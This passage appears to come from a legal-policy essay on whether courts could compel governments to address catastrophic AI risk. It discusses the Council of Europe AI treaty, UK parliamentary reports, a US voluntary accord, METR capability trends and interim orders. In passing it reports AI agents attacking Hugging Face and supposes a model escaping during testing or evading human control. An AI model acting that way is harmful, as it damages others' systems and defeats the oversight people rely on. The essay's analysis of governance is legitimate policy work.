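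The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe (BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). The EU is not a member, so at least three of the other four must come from member states. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If the fifth ratification came in mid-December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

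Even when in force, the convention might add little in EU countries. When the EU ratified it, the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so claimants who thought the Act too weak would be referred back to the Act. Norway, which has signed but not ratified, declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private actors, without naming a particular law.

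### Britain's missing bill

The United Kingdom has no general AI law for a court to enforce. On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes a single statutory regulator and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee would also ban the development of very powerful systems that might evade human control. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, which now depends on their cooperation. The report is only partly about catastrophe, because the committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions.

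The government had two months to respond to the committee's 20 recommendations (Rijo 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Privacy International says the deadline passed without any commitments (*PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*).

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a longer list of complaints. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment or require access to the model. Its recommendations include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

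Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI was at a tipping point, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions a cyber security bill and £500 million for testing and defence, but no AI bill.

These documents would help a claimant prove that ministers know about the danger. In October the AI minister said the country could not rely solely on companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A judge might reasonably ask why the government's testers still have no legal right to see a model before its release.

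British courts could do little about the missing bill. The Human Rights Act 1998, which lets them apply the ECHR, expressly exempts a failure to propose legislation. A claimant would have to take that complaint to Strasbourg or ask for something ministers can do without a new statute, such as publishing a risk assessment.

The United States has instead chosen a voluntary accord, which Donald Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which resemble parts of the second hypothetical order. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord has no legal force and that Trump called it "morally binding". If a company ignores its auditor, nobody can ask a judge to enforce the accord, and a later president could abandon it. Its one clear advantage is speed,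 because the companies signed it 11 weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Six years is a long time in AI

*Urgenda* took about six years from filing to final judgment, and the South Korean climate case took more than four. If the hypothetical case moved at *Urgenda*'s pace, it would end in early 2033.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks how quickly they are improving by giving them tasks and recording how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in that human time, that it completes half of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In May 2026 it put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is at least 270 times as long, or about eight doublings in three years.

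Several 2026 estimates put the horizon's doubling time at about four months, including those in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At that rate, the horizon would grow 16-fold in 16 months, which is less time than the 19 months the Hague District Court took to give the first judgment in *Urgenda*. Over six years it would double 18 times, from one hour to more than a century of full-time work. That figure is not a forecast, because the trend may not last nearly that long.

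METR's time-horizon measure shows that much of the evidence in a court file will describe obsolete models by the time the court rules. It doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Most of the tasks involve software, and a program that can do two days' work is not necessarily twice as likely to cause a disaster as one that can do a day's work. A model also fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its horizon, which would matter a great deal in a real attack or job. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

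A threshold based on evidence filed in 2027 would rest on six-year-old evidence by 2033, while a duty to assess current models would cover the models in use then. Courts can also act sooner than the date of a final judgment suggests. The order in *Urgenda* was in force from 2015, while the state appealed.

Regulators and politicians take time too. The Commission sent its November questions almost four months after the July attack. But politicians can change course quickly when something frightens them. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the Financial Times' view that AI seemed largely peripheral to Burnham when he took office in July. By the end of November, after a cyberattack on the welfare department and a warning from the AI Security Institute, he had taken charge of the subject himself. No court case could have produced that change in four months, but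 another event could draw his attention away just as quickly.

### Asking for an interim order

Claimants can ask for an interim order, which applies until the court decides the case. The judge usually requires a serious claim, an urgent danger, and harm from waiting that outweighs the harm from acting now. Getting a decision on the request can take days or weeks.

The uncertainty about AI makes urgency hard to prove. If experts cannot say whether a catastrophe is likely in the next two years, a judge will hesitate to impose large costs after only a preliminary hearing. A claimant could prove urgency more easily after a serious incident, particularly if the same model was still running.

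Interim orders are also better suited to stopping an activity than to setting up something new. France has an urgent procedure in which a judge should rule within 48 hours on a grave violation of a fundamental freedom. But in 2017 the Council of State refused to use it to order structural improvements at the overcrowded prison in Fresnes, because such measures could not take effect quickly. A request for an order to create an AI inspectorate would meet the same difficulty.

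The association should therefore ask only for limited orders at this stage. A judge could order the government to preserve its records of AI incidents, publish an assessment it has already written or suspend its own use of a system that has just caused harm. These orders could prevent an irreversible loss of evidence or reduce an immediate danger while the main case continued, though none would make a frontier model safe. A temporary ban on all advanced models would affect far more people, and the government would almost certainly ask a higher court to suspend it.

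### Developers beyond the court's reach

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that most of the advanced models come from firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind in London and Mistral in Paris are exceptions, but a European court cannot send inspectors to a laboratory in San Francisco. American constitutional law rarely requires the government to protect people from private companies, and Chinese courts cannot test national policy against the constitution.

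Governments have some influence through access to the European market, because a developer that wants to sell to hundreds of millions of people has a reason to accept independent testing, wherever it is based. EU countries would have to exert most of this influence through the Commission. But a developer could keep its most capable model out of Europe and use it internally, and if that model escaped during testing, it could still damage European computers. A sales ban would be even less effective against models whose developers publish their weights (the numbers that make a model work), because people can keep running copies they have already downloaded.

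Governments also buy AI, so a court could require ministers to consider catastrophic risk before buying it for hospitals or tax offices. Ministers could refuse to buy from developers that do not allow outside tests. Public contracts are probably too small a share of most developers' revenue to change how they train their models, but careful purchasing could still keep a country's essential services from depending on a system that nobody has checked.

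The Netherlands has an unusual form of influence because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. The government already decides which foreign customers may receive certain ASML equipment. In theory, a court-made duty in the Netherlands could require ministers to consider AI risk in those decisions. But judges would be very reluctant to dictate export policy, which also involves relations with the United States and China.

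Diplomacy is the most important option in the long run and the hardest for a court to supervise. A judge could order a government to have a negotiating position and report on its efforts, but could not order it to persuade other governments. Burnham wants the G20 group of the largest economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI at a summit in November 2027. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's dismissal of international guardrails, which a British court order would not have changed.

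The countries most likely to have a court-made duty have independent courts and strong human rights law, and many of them already regulate technology more strictly than others. Critics can therefore argue that the duty would bind only cautious states. This objection, like the one about less careful rivals, applies mainly to a ban on training. A duty on the state to test the AI systems it buys, report incidents and prepare essential services for an attack would benefit people in that country even if no other country adopted it.

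A cautious state may also become less cautious. The hypothetical order would matter most after an election, when new ministers who had not sought it would still have to publish an assessment and explain why they were ignoring their own testers.
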